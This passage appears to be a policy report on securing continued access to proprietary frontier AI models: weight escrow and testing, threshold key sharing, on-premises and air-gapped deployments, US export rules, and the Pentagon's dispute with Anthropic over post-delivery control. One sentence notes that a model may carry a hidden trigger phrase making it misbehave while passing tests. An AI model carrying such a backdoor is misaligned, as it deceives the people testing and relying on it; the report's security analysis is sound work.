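| Configuration | Records the architecture, number format, maximum input length and layout of messages | The model fails to load, or runs with worse answers |
| Safety filters | Screen requests and answers outside the main model | The customer runs a less protected model than the one it approved |
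| Hardware specification | Lists the processors, memory and network connections that work | The customer may buy machines that cannot run the model |
| Documentation and test cases | Explain installation and known faults, with sample requests and expected answers | Staff cannot tell whether the restored model works properly |

Some of the serving code will belong to other companies, so the customer has to check that those licences also survive. The filters can be even harder to handle. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, so a full deposit would need to include a second proprietary model. The parties could instead agree that the restored system will refuse those requests, which would make the deposit smaller but change what the customer can do with it.

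Even with a complete deposit, a customer cannot resume service quickly unless it already has accelerators (the specialised processors that run AI models) and people who know how to use them. Suppose the bank orders its servers on the day its supplier fails. If delivery takes twelve weeks, and installing and testing the model takes another three, the bank cannot use the model until 105 days after the failure, which is longer than the 90 days it wanted to survive. How quickly the agent releases the deposit hardly matters here, because the deposit would arrive long before the servers.

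If the servers are already in place, the wait falls to about five weeks, with two for the supplier to object and three for installation. A team that has rehearsed the installation might need only a few days after the release. The bank already plans to buy three servers for its open-weight model. If those have enough memory, it could load the deposited model onto them, and the deposit would add little to the hardware bill.

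Staff are harder to keep in reserve. In a 2019 review of insurers' contingency plans, the Prudential Regulation Authority listed as good practice contract terms for transferring a failed provider's employees to the insurer. That might work for people who administer insurance policies, but if a frontier developer collapsed, its rivals would probably outbid a bank for its engineers. The bank should therefore train its own staff or retain a specialist firm beforehand.

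Codekeeper likewise treats keeping a system running as separate from the deposit. Keeping a large model running requires processors on standby, which cost far more than storage.

### Testing a deposit without exposing it

The agent has to establish that the deposit is complete and works, preferably without its staff being able to copy the weights. Part of this can be done with a hash, a short number computed from a file of any size. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash. The developer can publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights. Each month, the agent can recompute the hash of the encrypted file to confirm that the file has not changed.

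That check gives no information about the contents. An encrypted file of random numbers would pass it every month. Someone therefore has to decrypt the deposit at least once and run it under supervision, in the following way:

1. The agent installs the deposit on an isolated machine, following only the deposited instructions. The developer's engineers may watch but not help.
2. The machine decrypts the weights and records their hash.
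3. The customer supplies a few hundred requests that the developer has not seen, and sends the same requests to the live service.
4. The agent compares the two sets of answers, and ideally the probabilities the model assigned to each token. Small differences are normal, because processors round numbers differently when they handle requests in different groups.
5. The machine encrypts the tested weights again for storage and erases the readable copy. The agent records the hash of the new encrypted file for its monthly checks.

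The unseen requests guard against the developer depositing a smaller or older model, whether by accident or on purpose. Keeping the developer's engineers out of the installation shows whether the documentation is good enough to use after the developer has gone.

A trial has shown that two organisations can run a model together while each keeps its material secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions and answers. The non-profit OpenMined placed both in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that neither side could look into. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute could not read the weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

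An escrow agent could use the same method to test a deposit. That test would be harder than the trial, however, which was a safety evaluation with Anthropic there to provide the model, so nobody had to recover it from files left by a defunct company.

Testing also creates an opportunity for theft, because the weights have to be readable somewhere. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks firms to manage the risks that testing exit plans may cause, and gives data theft as an example. It makes sense to check hashes often and run the full test only when the agent receives a new version or the planned hardware changes.

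How quickly a deposit goes out of date depends on what the customer needs. Suppose the customer always uses the newest model and the developer releases one every 84 days, which was the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If the developer takes 20 business days to deposit each version and the agent takes two weeks to test it, the tested copy is one version behind for 42 of every 84 days. A hospital that has approved one exact version can ignore new releases, but it still needs security fixes for the serving code and improved safety filters. A copy of Fable 5 deposited in early June would have lacked the safety filter that Anthropic trained during the suspension.

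Codekeeper advertises daily deposits, which suit source code that changes every day, but finished weights stay the same until the next version. A permanent connection between the developer's weight storage and an outside agent would give attackers another way in for almost no benefit, so physically delivering each version is probably better.

### Dividing the key among several holders

An encrypted deposit needs a keyholder other than the developer, because the customer wants to keep using the model if the developer fails or refuses to provide it. But if the escrow agent holds the whole key, its staff can decrypt the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can deploy the model until an oversight body grants a key. That proposal is meant to slow deployment. In an escrow arrangement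 meant to ensure continuity, relying on a single outside keyholder would be a risk, because the customer would lose the model if that keyholder refused or failed.

Threshold key sharing avoids relying on a single key holder. Software splits the key into shares, and any group of holders that reaches a chosen size can combine its shares to recover the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

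For a scheme that requires three of five shares, the method uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola but two points fit many. The software chooses a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the key, and gives each holder its height at a different nonzero value of x. Any three holders can combine their shares to reconstruct the parabola and recover the key.

The calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing. Take the prime 17, a key of 7 and the curve

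f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17).

The five shares, f(1) to f(5), are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The first three holders recover the key by computing

3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7.

If only the first two cooperate, they know that the key is f(3) − 3, but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, and so could the key. A real key has about 77 digits, so guessing it is infeasible. The method divides only the key, so each share fits on a piece of paper even if the encrypted weights fill a terabyte.

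Suppose the five holders are the developer, the bank, the escrow agent, the bank's regulator and an independent law firm, and any three of them can unlock the model. The bank can then unlock it without the developer if any two of the agent, the regulator and the law firm agree. Those three could also unlock it together against the wishes of both the bank and the developer, which the developer may find hard to accept.

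The bank's chance of success depends on the threshold. If the developer has disappeared and each of the other three outside holders has an independent 90% chance of responding in time, the bank has about a 97% chance of getting the two shares it needs. If the scheme required four shares out of five, the bank would need all three, and its chance would fall to 73%. If the developer insists that every combination include its own share, it keeps a veto, and the copy no longer protects against the developer's refusal or disappearance.

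The holders' location also matters. If the developer and the agent are both American and a US order forbids them to cooperate, the bank needs both the regulator and the law firm, and the chance that both cooperate is 81%. The law may also forbid the remaining holders to act, even if they are mathematically able to.

Threshold sharing protects the key only until the holders combine their shares. The whole key then exists on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to keep it. A key that expires unless someone renews it can limit this risk, but the renewal can also fail. The holders also need to check that their shares are genuine, which they can do during the supervised test by using three shares to decrypt the deposit. They can then change the key before the agent stores the deposit again.

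### Existing proposals and promises

No escrow agreement for the weights of a proprietary frontier model appears to be public as of December 2026. Companies rarely publish such contracts, so private ones may exist. Escrow is also missing from some policy discussions where one might expect it. A week after the June order, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recommended that Europe build computing capacity, coordinate with other middle powers and invest in its own models, but did not mention escrow.

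The nearest commercial suggestion comes from State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, an unsigned guide that recommends quarterly deposits of weights that customers have fine-tuned on their own data. These deposits may be of limited use, because developers often store the fine-tuning as a small file of changes to the original model, which the customer cannot run without the original weights.

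A technical proposal from September 2026, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, comes closer. It is an open standard for releasing encrypted weights only to approved hardware and software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the release conditions are stored alongside the model on the customer's machines, and that a change in the measured software can change the decision to release. These conditions protect the developer from a customer who might run the weights in an unapproved way, but an escrow contract would still have to define what happens when the developer fails. The standard is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

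Anthropic's public commitment to preserve old models serves part of the same purpose as escrow. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as it exists. Its reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model, the needs of researchers, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

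In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights as more than other AI labs had done, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using the old models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date.

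A hospital that depends on a retired model therefore knows that the weights still exist but has no right to run them. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, so it would lapse in an insolvency, the main event for which most customers would want a deposit. Anthropic already stores the files, so placing an encrypted copy of a retired model with an agent would add little to its storage costs. It would still have to weigh the added risk of theft.

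## Running a proprietary model in a customer's or a nation's data centre

A customer with an escrow deposit cannot run the model until someone releases, decrypts and installs the weights. Some developers now sell a proprietary model that runs in the customer's own building from the start. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that Claude could run on customers' premises for the first time. The customer gains almost no control over the weights under this arrangement.

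### Who supplies and runs an AI Factory

AWS launched the product, AWS AI Factories (AWS, 2025), a year before adding Claude to it. The customer provides floor space, electricity and cooling in a building it owns or leases. AWS installs AI processors (its own Trainium chips or Nvidia's), networking, storage and software. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), AWS operates the installation to the same standards as its own data centres. Each installation serves a single customer or a group the customer chooses, such as several agencies of one government.

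AWS authorises only its own personnel to operate the machines, so the customer's engineers cannot take them over. The customer can, however, negotiate the nationality or security clearance required of local staff. Installation takes roughly three to six months after the customer hands over a finished data centre, so the imaginary bank would have to order its AI Factory long before the trouble began.

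Every AI Factory belongs to a parent Region, which is AWS's term for a group of its data centres in one area. The customer's staff reach the installation through the Region's usual control panel and network addresses, and a private AWS link connects it to the Region. Prompts and answers can stay in the building, because AWS handles customer data there unless the customer connects a service in the Region. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) notes that management stays tied to the Region, so the site is on-premises but not air-gapped.

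In *Claude on-premises*, Cornelißen (2026) found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running the service without a network connection. Claude might keep answering for a while after the connection failed, since the computation happens on site, but a customer who needs this should ask AWS to disconnect the link and show how long Claude keeps answering.

Customers run Claude on site through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from many developers. They can choose from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Claude Fable is available only in a limited number of regions. New models arrive on site when they appear in AWS's own Regions. Neither Wheatley nor Cornelißen lists Mythos. A bank's best reason for a local copy was to find flaws in its payment systems with Mythos, but it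 would probably not get Mythos this way.

Amazon says three organisations are "looking to bring Claude on-premises": Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian legal-technology company; and Petrobras, the Brazilian energy company. Wheatley reports that Akbank is already using the service for customer support and risk management, but Amazon's wording is safer to rely on because installation takes months.

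### What the companies promise about data and about weights

Nearly all the published promises concern the customer's data. Amazon says that the model processes prompts and answers inside the customer's security perimeter, that model developers have no access to customer content, and that neither they nor AWS train models on it. AWS also advertises "Zero Operator Access", meaning its own staff cannot log in to the machines or read their memory. This feature depends on Nitro v7, a new version of AWS's security hardware. For a bank whose regulator forbids customer records to leave the building, these promises address the main problem, although Cornelißen found no independent test of the access claim. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) sensibly advises buyers to get each promise written into the contract, because an announcement is not binding.

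The weights receive much less attention, although they must be on site while the model is running. Amazon's main statement on their protection is that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but it does not list those requirements. An outsider cannot tell whether the requirements match the protection Anthropic promises for its own storage, or which class of attacker on RAND's scale they are meant to stop.

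Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports Amazon's claim that Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. That makes sense if the hardware protects weights as well as prompts, since an operator who cannot read a machine's memory cannot read the weights in it. But the weights also have to be stored somewhere when the machine restarts, and someone has to hold the key that decrypts them. Cornelißen found no published information on who owns the weights on site, and no suggestion that a customer could keep them.

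AWS offers customer-managed keys, which let a customer control the encryption of its own stored data, even from outside AWS's cloud. These keys have no stated connection with the model weights. Buyers could easily misread the offer, because a customer might hold the keys to its data in an AI Factory and still be unable to decrypt the model.

The arrangement adds to Anthropic's risk mainly through new locations rather than new custodians. AWS explains that it already operates the software that runs Claude on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates it on a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic was therefore trusting AWS with running copies before December. Some of those copies will now sit in buildings that a bank or an oil company owns, guards and cleans. KBY Technologies notes that AWS's staff and the customer's staff will share the space, so the two have to agree on escorts and out-of-hours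 access. The hardware has to withstand physical tampering as well as an administrator's attempts to log in remotely.

Several commercial terms are also missing. AWS sets the price only after a joint assessment with the customer. KBY Technologies found no list of countries, no statement of whether the Claude offer is a preview or a full release, and no explanation of what happens to the hardware when a customer leaves. A prospective buyer should also ask where the encrypted weights file is stored, who can release its key, and whether the model restarts after a power cut if the site cannot reach AWS.

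### What the customer gains when supply is interrupted

An AI Factory is in effect reserved capacity in the customer's own building. It protects the customer from surges in other customers' demand, but the supplier can still cut it off.

If Anthropic became insolvent, AWS would still have the weights, the machines and people who know how to run them, which would put it in a better position than most escrow beneficiaries. Whether AWS could lawfully keep running the model would depend on its contract with Anthropic, which the customer has not signed and probably cannot read. If AWS withdrew, the customer would be left with machines that its own staff are not authorised to operate. Either company can also retire a model, and a hospital that had approved one exact version would have no more say in that decision than a public cloud customer.

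A US order like the one in June 2026 would probably stop the service too, since both companies are American. The evidence supports Cornelißen's conclusion that the product is much better at keeping the supplier from seeing a customer's data than at letting the customer carry on without the supplier.

AWS AI Factories may also be too large for a customer whose only worry is continuity. AWS designed them for organisations that run AI at scale, with networks that can join thousands of processors. The imaginary bank spends about $2.2 million a year on tokens, and its essential work needs only a few servers. AWS publishes no price for AI Factories, but the bank still has good reason to try its second supplier and its open-weight model first.

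### OpenAI: one offer with weights on site and one without

Business Quarter and *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026) report that OpenAI's models are joining AI Factories on similar terms. Business Quarter adds that the selection will vary by place, but does not name the models. OpenAI's best models were already on Bedrock in AWS's own data centres. Amazon (2026) announced general availability of GPT-6 Astra there on 8 September, and on 1 December OpenAI (2026) extended access to GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers. A model offered on Bedrock may not be available on a customer's own premises, so a buyer needs the list of on-premises models for its own country.

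OpenAI's partnership with the computer maker Dell differs from this arrangement, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because Dell also sells something called an AI Factory. The headline of the May announcement promises to bring Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to "hybrid and on-premises enterprise environments", but the commitments in the text are narrower (OpenAI, 2026). Codex "will connect with" Dell's data platform, where businesses keep documents and code on their own machines, and the two companies "will also explore" how Codex and other OpenAI products could connect with Dell's AI Factory. OpenAI does not mention placing weights with the customer.

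The partnership therefore only connects Codex to local data. An agent such as Codex can read files and run commands on a local machine while the model directing it runs in a distant data centre, with each step crossing the network. In the announcement, a Dell executive speaks of deploying AI "within their premises", which is accurate for the agent and the data but misleading about the model. The customer gets an assistant that can work with its internal documents but stops working if OpenAI's service does. The weights cannot be stolen from the customer's building because they are not stored there.

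### Google, Microsoft and the smaller developers

Google was willing to let its models run without a link to the company sooner than its rivals were. Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's building and comes in connected and air-gapped versions. The connected version relies on Google's public cloud for management, much as an AI Factory relies on its Region. The air-gapped version never needs a link to Google, and Google, a partner company or the customer can operate it. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version and offered a preview on the connected one. Singaporean government agencies were among the early users.

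Google uses confidential computing on Nvidia's processors to keep the customer's prompts private and to keep the weights from whoever runs the machines. It has to rely heavily on that hardware because it cannot monitor the model or send an urgent fix across an air gap. Updates arrive only when the operator carries them in. The same isolation makes this version useful for continuity, because an installed Gemini model could keep running despite a broken cable or a dispute with Google, provided the software does not contain a licence that expires. The buyer should get Google's answer on that point in writing.

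Microsoft sells several kinds of sovereign cloud. Its Sovereign Public Cloud runs in Microsoft's European data centres with extra controls, including European staff who supervise remote access. Its Sovereign Private Cloud runs on hardware in the customer's building and can work without an outside connection. In February 2026 Microsoft added support for large models to the private version through a product called Foundry Local, whose catalogue has consisted mostly of models with published weights. Such a system can keep running through almost any interruption, but it resembles the bank's open-weight fallback more than a copy of a proprietary frontier model.

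The national partner clouds, in which a domestic company runs Microsoft's technology, come closest to a frontier model under local control. France has Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, and Germany has Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", which would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos from 2026. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI processors. A German company would direct the staff, but SAP and OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would hold the key to the weights.

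In April 2025 Microsoft also made a promise that resembles escrow: to keep backup copies of its code in a secure store in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it ever had to suspend its services. That could keep Delos's cloud software working after a cut-off. But the promise was about Microsoft's code, and OpenAI's weights belong to another company, so Delos might still have no right to run the model on its cloud.

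Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, give customers far more control by licensing proprietary models for them to run on their own machines. When Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it advertised that customers could host the model themselves on as few as four processors. Cohere packages its models as software containers that customers can install in their own cloud accounts or behind an air gap. Its Command A model needs only two processors. Without special hardware protection, the customer's administrators can ordinarily copy the weights.

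These companies can offer looser terms because their models are less capable than the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A thief gains less by stealing them, and customers would have little reason to choose them if they came with the same restrictions. A bank handling fraud alerts or a hospital sorting referrals may not need a more capable model. A US order would also have less direct force over a French or Canadian company, although both depend on American chips.

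The table compares these offers. "Probably" marks a conclusion drawn from how the product works, because the suppliers have not published the relevant term.

| Offer | Location of the model | Operator | Who can read the weights | Network dependence | Who controls updates | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | Customer's building | AWS | Undisclosed; AWS states that its staff cannot read the machines' memory | Management through an AWS Region | AWS and Anthropic | Service probably stops |
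| OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories | Customer's building | AWS | Undisclosed; same hardware | Management through an AWS Region | AWS and OpenAI | Service probably stops |
| OpenAI Codex with Dell | Remote data centres; only the data is local | OpenAI or its cloud hosts | Nobody at the customer's site | Probably constant | OpenAI | Service stops |
| Gemini, connected | Customer's building | Google | Hardware should exclude the customer | Management through Google's cloud | Google | Service probably stops |
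| Gemini, air-gapped | Customer's building | Google, a partner or the customer | Hardware should exclude the operator | None | Google supplies them, the operator installs them | Installed version probably continues unless a licence expires |
| OpenAI for Germany | German data centres | Delos | Undisclosed | Customers connect to a national cloud | Microsoft and OpenAI supply them | Depends on the key and on Delos's rights |
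| Microsoft Foundry Local | Customer's building | Customer | Anyone, if the model is open-weight | Can run disconnected | Customer installs them | Open-weight models continue |
| Mistral or Cohere, self-hosted | Customer's building or cloud account | Customer | Usually the customer's administrators | None required | Developer supplies them, customer installs them | Model probably runs on; the licence decides whether that is lawful |

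In the table, developers let a customer's own staff read the weights only when the model is open or some way behind the frontier. For frontier models, they rely on either an operator they trust or hardware that should hide the weights from everyone. Air-gapped Gemini is the best of these arrangements for a customer who wants continuity, and it also makes the developer depend most on that hardware.

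### When sending weights abroad needs a licence

An American developer that puts a copy of its model weights in Istanbul or São Paulo is exporting them, even if the machines belong to another American company. Whether the developer needs a licence under the Export Administration Regulations depends on how the rules classify the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items not on the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's catalogue of sensitive goods and technology, can go to most customers in most countries without a licence.

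In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added an entry to the US export control list, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework.

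The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. No general licence requirement for weights appears to have replaced it. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a special letter about Fable 5's weights, which it probably would not have needed to do if a standing rule had already covered them. The announcement did not by itself remove the rule's text from the regulations, so an exporter should check the current list before relying on this.

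The rule would have complicated the December offer if it had survived. Neither Turkey nor Brazil was among the 18 partners, so Akbank and Petrobras could not have received the weights of a covered model under the exception. Anthropic might have argued that the recipient was AWS, an American company working in the customers' buildings. A future rule could raise the same question of who receives the weights, and Anthropic's argument would be weaker if the customer insisted on holding the key.

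Under the rules that remain, a developer needs a licence to send unlisted weights abroad mainly in these cases:

- **The destination is under embargo.** Iran and North Korea are examples.
- **The recipient is restricted.** The department keeps an Entity List of organisations to which ordinary exports need a licence.
- **The use is prohibited.** This includes work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and use by certain countries' military-intelligence services.
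- **The government has sent the company an "is informed" letter.** Anthropic received one in June.

A bank in Turkey would normally fall under none of these. A model built for military purposes could come under the separate, stricter rules on arms exports, and classified weights have their own rules. The processors need a separate check, because the controls on advanced AI chips are tighter than those on weights. A developer might be free to send a model to a country where AWS needs a licence to send the machines that would run it.

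The regulations do not treat sending or storing unclassified technology under strong end-to-end encryption as an export, as long as it isn't deliberately stored in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But they treat handing over the key, knowing that it will reveal the technology, like exporting the technology itself. An escrow agent in Vienna could therefore hold an encrypted deposit through a period of new controls, and the licence question would arise when someone tried to release the key. An AI Factory allows no such delay, because the site must decrypt the weights abroad to answer the first request.

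The customer may have spent months preparing a building before a new letter arrives. The customer's contract should state which company applies for the export licence, whether an existing model may keep running while the application is pending, and who pays for the idle machines if the government refuses.

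## Placing a copy in a classified network

A developer needs no export licence to deliver weights to its own government, and a classified network has stronger security than a bank could provide. But the network is air-gapped, so the developer cannot install or later correct the model remotely. People inside have to do by hand much of what a cloud company does over a network connection.

### How a model crosses an air gap

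Agencies follow broadly the same sequence, though the details differ and many are secret. The developer packs the weights with the serving code, tokenizer and filters also needed for an escrow deposit. It encrypts the package and adds a digital signature, which lets the recipient check who produced the files and whether anyone has changed them. A courier carries the drives to the site. Some networks also accept files through a data diode, a link with a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so data can enter but not leave.

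Staff open the package on a quarantine machine that has no link to the classified network, check its signature and scan it for malicious software. The file that stores the weights can be dangerous. Python's pickle format, long used for model weights, can run commands as the file loads, so inspectors may insist on a format that stores only numbers. The serving code takes longer to inspect because it relies on many outside libraries. No scan can show that the weights are harmless, since a model might behave well in every test but badly when a prompt contains a trigger phrase known only to whoever trained it.

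Testers next run the model on isolated machines like the ones it will use. They measure how well it does the agency's own tasks and check that it doesn't pass secret material to users who lack the right clearance. A senior official reads the results and accepts the remaining risk in writing, a decision that US agencies call an authorisation to operate. Administrators install the model only after that decision. The drives that carried it in normally stay inside, because agencies treat storage that has been connected to a classified system as classified.

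Each update goes through the same steps. Suppose an agency needs one day for transport, three for inspection, fifteen for testing, ten for approval and two for installation. An update then takes 31 days, and a faster courier would save less than one. The agency can save more time by sorting updates according to what they change. A new safety filter is a small separate program, and testers might clear it in a few days by running it against known attacks. New weights can change any answer the model gives, so they need the full set of tests.

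### The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos

The best-documented delivery was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). That May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

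Vox reports that Venado moved to a secure network in August, about three months after the weights arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) mentioned the move in its 28 August announcement but dated it only to "earlier this year", and did not describe the briefcases. If Vox has the order right, the laboratory got o3 into the classified network by moving the computer that already held it. It can't repeat this for later models because Venado is now inside the network, so it has to transfer their weights in separately.

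The laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. That December, OpenAI confirmed in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it had deployed reasoning models on Venado, but it did not name any newer than o3.

The government owns Venado, although a contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos. Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, share the machine. They send requests from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, so they don't need access to the weight files. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the model. The move to the secure network cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado.

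OpenAI has no live connection to the copy, so its oversight depends on people. The January agreement provided for "careful and selective review of use cases" and for advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Neither party's announcement covers who holds the key to the weights, or what happens if OpenAI objects to a use and the laboratory disagrees. The laboratory would be in a strong position in such a dispute because the copy runs on its own machine.

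### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX (which includes xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The War Department said the AI was for "lawful operational use" and named two levels of network, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

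An agreement did not mean that a model was in place. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation to deploy on classified networks.

The Pentagon also did not disclose where each model runs. A model could run on a machine the government owns, as at Los Alamos, or in a cloud provider's classified region. Such a region is a group of data centres, separate from the provider's public cloud, that its staff with security clearances operate for government agencies. Some of the eight companies mainly build models and others mainly supply machines, so some of the models probably run in regions belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle.

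| Model | Where it runs | Developer's role after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 for the weapons laboratories | Government supercomputer at Los Alamos | Reviews use cases; cleared researchers advise |
| OpenAI's models for the Pentagon | A cloud that OpenAI did not name | Runs and updates the filters; cleared engineers assist |
| Google's Gemini for the Pentagon | Probably Google's own air-gapped cloud | Cannot see requests or answers; the government can ask it to adjust filters |
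| Anthropic's Claude, before the Pentagon ordered its removal | Classified networks, through software from the defence contractor Palantir | None, according to Anthropic |
| Models from SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI, which reached its agreement at the end of February, has published the most about its terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only deployment", with no copies on devices in the field. OpenAI keeps control of the safety filters, and its cleared engineers and researchers take part in the work. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that, at signing, OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. A later amendment requires a new agreement before military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) can use the service.

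OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and then lists limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI says these limits will hold even if the government later changes the law, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published clauses support this claim better for weapons than for surveillance. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but require surveillance to be consistent with "applicable laws", which could include future ones.

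In April, Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon accesses Gemini through a software interface and can request changes to its safety settings, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Under the terms, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports. More than 580 Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work because they thought restrictions on use could not be enforced on a network Google cannot monitor.

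Google's air-gapped cloud was authorised for secret data in May 2025 and had already been authorised for top-secret data. But Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* relays a report that Google also had little hardware inside the approved boundary and was discussing more racks of processors with the Pentagon. A customer should therefore ask how many requests a model can handle on a classified network, as well as whether it is authorised to run there.

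OpenAI expects to verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, while Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on air-gapped networks. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI's cleared staff work inside the network and read the filters' results there. But OpenAI published its account the day after reaching the agreement, so it was describing a plan. It also did not explain how filter updates would reach the air-gapped network or how much the cleared staff would be allowed to see.

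### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of these developers to have a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its dispute with the Pentagon became a test of who controls a copy after delivery. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the appeals court's opinion.

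In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, a deadline of 2 September.

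Much of the department's reasoning came from a memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael. He pointed to Anthropic's refusal and to its power to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also described an episode in which one of the company's executives had queried how a contractor used Claude during a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

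Anthropic told the court in April that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company cannot see how it is used and has no kill switch or other technical means of controlling it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. The company added that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it. The claim that Anthropic has no kill switch is plausible, because a stop command cannot cross an air gap. A supplier could still build an expiry date into the software before delivery, but the court did not rely on any such mechanism.

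On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They answered the argument about a kill switch by saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

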